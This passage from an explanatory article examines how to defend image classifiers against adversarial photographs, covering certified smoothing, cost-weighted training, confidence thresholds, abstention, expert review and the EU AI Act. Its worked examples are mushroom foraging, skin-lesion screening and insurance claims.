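The system also has to estimate the shares from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies give 8,000 votes for the true species and 200 for the edible one, cautious estimates at 99.9% confidence reduce the radius from 0.72 to about 0.69. Xin and colleagues' procedure returns no label if it can't establish a positive radius.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with guarantees that don't depend on sampling, points out two weaknesses of smoothing. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model, which would be slow and expensive for a phone app. Smoothing also has a small chance of certifying an image whose label an attack can change. Researchers usually keep that chance below 0.1%, but in the foraging example a mushroom stops being worth eating when the probability of death is also about 0.1%.

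Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the range from black to white, could easily hide the ring on a stem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, often with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that such models estimate the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it trained on. Training the classifier to handle these pictures improved the results. With look-alike species, a model that fills in plausible detail might also draw a ring that isn't there or leave out one that is.

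*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certified robustness methods are still far from ready for wide deployment.

### Results with unequal costs

Xin and colleagues also train the classifier to increase the radius. Their training loss adds one penalty for small radii on ordinary images and another, weighted by the cost matrix, for small radii against harmful labels. Both penalties apply only to images that the model already labels correctly but whose radius isn't yet large enough, so training concentrates on images where it can still improve the radius.

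On CIFAR-10, a smoothing method that accounts for how harmful each error is correctly labelled 54.8% of cat pictures with a guarantee against a total change of 0.5, when every wrong label counted as harmful. The best method that ignores differences in harm reached 27.3%. When only "dog" counted as harmful, the figures were 92.4% and 58.0%. Overall accuracy was about 67% in both cases, similar to the other smoothing methods but far below an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. In one series of tests, increasing the weight on robustness raised the guaranteed share of cat pictures from 22% to 81% but lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 58%.

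In a test on cats mistaken for dogs, with a smaller budget of 0.25, the newer method had a guaranteed share of 93.5%, close to the 92.4% for Zhang and Evans's method, but its overall accuracy was much higher, at 80.9% compared with 61.2%. The newer method also works on full ImageNet, where it improved protection by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points in tests that included street signs and traffic lights.

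The medical test by Xin and colleagues comes closest to a real reversal of a label's meaning. The model sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and they weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the opposite error. Earlier training methods for smoothed classifiers include SmoothMix, MACER and SmoothAdv.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Malignant lesions found and guaranteed |
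|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| SmoothAdv with extra weight on costly cases | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Xin and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The new method raised the share of malignant lesions with guaranteed protection to 34.4%, from 21.1% for the best ordinary method, but almost two-thirds were still unprotected. The model missed most of these even without an attack, since it failed to detect 58.7% of malignant lesions in unaltered photographs. That makes it unsuitable for ruling out cancer. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because SmoothMix scored almost the same while detecting fewer than 1% of malignant lesions.

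With two labels, the only wrong label is the harmful one, so the radius against reversal equals the standard radius, and the improvement must come from the training. About five in six of the malignant lesions that the model found also had a guarantee, nearly the same proportion as for MACER. The new method therefore seems to have helped mainly by finding more cancers.

### How sure the app should be

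Even a well-defended classifier gives some wrong labels, so the next safeguard is to require more certainty before anyone acts on one. Shen and colleagues state the usual rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. In the foraging cost matrix, calling a toxic species edible is 1000 times worse than calling an edible one toxic, so "edible" is justified only if the probability of toxicity is below about 0.1%. An app that returns the most likely species in effect uses a threshold of around 50%.

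The lower threshold can greatly reduce errors that no attacker caused. A blurred photograph or an unusual specimen often leads the classifier to divide its probability among several species, and even a small probability for a toxic one is then enough to reject the mushroom. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Among mushrooms that the classifier calls 99.9% likely to be edible, no more than one in a thousand should be toxic. To support that claim, a developer would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no toxic ones. Overconfident classifiers fail this test, and the threshold then protects users less than it appears to.

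An attacker can change the classifier's probabilities along with its label. In the linear example, moving each pixel value by two levels was enough to make "edible" the likelier answer, while pushing the probability of "toxic" below 0.1% would take 14 levels. The threshold therefore makes that attack harder, although a 14-level change may still be hard to see in a textured photograph of a forest floor. Much smaller changes can fool deep networks, and the confident wrong diagnoses that Finlayson and colleagues produced would pass any threshold. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the attacker controls the probability being checked.

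Smoothing limits that control. In the example of a 98% vote for "leave it", by the same calculation, an attacker needs a total change of at least 2.57 to bring the vote below 0.1%, compared with 1.03 to bring it below half. A change of 2.57 spread evenly across the image is still less than two grey levels per value. The rule would also reject many edible mushrooms, because very few photographs would get 99.9% of their votes for edible species under heavy noise.

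### Evidence from outside the photograph

A second check is most useful when it can be right even though the first is wrong. Another classifier given the same photograph lacks the same details, and an attack made for one model often works on another. In the invented example below, an app has labelled a mushroom edible, but there is still a 5% chance that it is toxic. Each second check also returns "edible", as it would for 95% of edible mushrooms.

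| Second check | Share of the first app's missed toxic mushrooms that it also passes | Remaining chance of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Another classifier, attacked photograph | 90% | 4.7% |
| Another classifier, ordinary photograph | 50% | 2.7% |
| Another classifier with fully independent errors | 5% | 0.28% |
| Expert with the mushroom in hand | 1% | 0.06% |

Only the expert brings the chance below 0.1%. Even a second classifier with fully independent errors isn't enough here.

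A forager can gather other evidence. To make a spore print, the forager leaves the cap on paper for several hours and looks at the colour of the spores that fall. Death caps leave a white print and common field mushrooms a dark brown one, so the print can distinguish them. It can't distinguish a death cap from *Amanita citrina*, which also has white spores. Smell can add a clue, but people describe smells differently and some toxic species smell pleasant. An expert can combine these signs with the base of the stem, which is often underground and missing from the photograph.

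An attacker would have to tamper with the mushroom itself or swap it to defeat these checks. But checking one mushroom doesn't show that the whole basket is safe. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental mixing of edible and toxic species as one route to poisoning, including in wild mushrooms sold at markets.

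Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. Dimitrova and colleagues describe genetic tests that identify a mushroom's species, but few people would order one for a single meal. They also report on a Slovak study of 698 patients with suspected death cap poisoning. A urine test for the poison missed no cases between 6 and 47 hours after the meal, while a blood test had no diagnostic value. Doctors can use the urine test to detect a wrong label in time to guide treatment, but only after the person has eaten the mushroom.

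The same reasoning applies to other uses. Altering a photograph of a mole does not change the result of a biopsy, and a car can check a speed limit sign against its map.

### Abstaining, reviewing, waiting or saying less

Outside evidence costs time and money, so a system needs a rule for when to seek it. The main options fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
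| Abstention | Fewer answers and more work for experts | The attack makes the classifier confident, or the user turns to another app |
| Human review | Expert time on every case | The reviewer trusts the label or sees the same altered photograph |
| Delay before an irreversible act | A later meal, payment or operation | Nobody gathers new evidence while waiting |
| No edibility advice | The loss of correct warnings | The user looks up the wrong species name |

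A classifier abstains when it passes a case on without labeling it. The cost matrix can determine when it should do this. Suppose that asking an expert is half as bad as wasting a mushroom and that the expert is always right. With the foraging cost matrix, eating the mushroom is then the best choice only if the probability that it is deadly is below 0.05%, and throwing it away is best only if that probability is above 50%. Everything in between should go to the expert. This rule would have caught the first example of an altered photograph, but it would miss an attack that pushed the death cap's probability below 0.05%.

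*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a system that provably refuses every adversarial example within its budget but also refuses some clean images. The linear classifier shows how such a guarantee is possible. A change of two levels per value can shift its score by at most 1.18. If the system refuses to label any photograph with a score within 1.18 of zero, no permitted change can move a score from one side of this zone to the other. The system would then refuse the altered death cap, at −0.18, but also the original, at +1.00, which the classifier had labelled correctly.

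The same paper contrasts this with an older method that never flags a clean image but misses some attacks. The newer method's guarantee suits mushroom identification better, because a false "edible" does far more harm than a refusal. In a busy clinic or warehouse, though, an attacker could exploit refusals by slightly altering many images, leaving reviewers less time for each refused case.

Human review works best when the reviewer examines the object and reaches a judgement before seeing the label. The mammography trials found that reviewers who see the label first miss many of its errors. Judging the object first takes longer than just confirming the machine's answer, and there are far fewer mushroom experts than app users.

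An insurer may not need to review every claim if cheating carries a penalty. In the earlier example, an altered photograph cost 300 to prepare and had a 60% chance of earning 1,000 if nobody checked it. If the insurer checks only one claim in ten, the attacker still expects a profit of 240 per photograph. The attacker would expect a loss if the fine for each altered photograph that a reviewer finds were more than 2,400. A fine does not prevent honest errors, and this calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises the alteration.

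Delay is useful when it produces new evidence. An insurer could hold a payment until it has compared the photograph with the patient's earlier ones, and a forager could keep the mushrooms in the refrigerator until an expert has seen them. Tasting a little and waiting for symptoms is dangerous because amatoxins act slowly. According to Dimitrova and colleagues, the first symptoms can take as long as 24 to 36 hours to appear, and they later ease while the liver damage gets worse, so a patient may seem to be recovering. Some decisions, such as a car's response to a stop sign, cannot be delayed.

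An app can also name the species without saying whether it is edible, but this protects the developer more than the user. If the app identifies a death cap as *Amanita citrina*, the user can look up that name and reach the same wrong conclusion, with more confidence because they checked a second source. Leaving out edibility also removes the app's correct warnings.

A compromise is for the app to give warnings but never an all-clear. It would display "toxic" whenever there is serious reason to suspect that a mushroom is toxic, and otherwise display that a photograph can't show that a mushroom is safe. This removes the false all-clear, which is the most harmful false message. Some users would still take the absence of a warning as permission to eat the mushroom, so the app should show the second message every time.

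### Official advice and law

Health agencies set a stricter rule than most apps. The French agency Anses advises against eating any mushroom identified with a phone app, because the risk of error is high. It tells anyone in doubt to have the whole harvest checked by a specialist, such as a pharmacist or a member of a mycological society. It also recommends photographing the mushrooms before cooking them, so that a poison centre can identify them if someone falls ill. Dimitrova and colleagues accept that apps may help with early triage but say they are no substitute for expert identification, toxicological tests or clinical judgement.

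The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore their output, and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

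Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial examples. It doesn't specify how large a perturbation the system must withstand or set a maximum error rate, and it doesn't mention label reversals. A developer could therefore report a high overall accuracy and leave out how often the system calls a malignant lesion benign, so buyers should ask for that figure.

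High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first is AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, which includes many medical devices and would probably cover the retinal screening system described earlier. The second is a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, policing, and setting prices for life and health insurance. A private insurer's program for approving claims doesn't clearly fall under the insurance item. Cars have their own safety rules, which lawmakers must update with the Act's requirements in mind. An ordinary mushroom app can make fatal errors, but it appears in neither group, so Articles 14 and 15 probably don't apply to it.

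The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU has since passed an amending law that postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a hospital that wants these protections has to rely on existing medical-device law or write them into its supplier contract.
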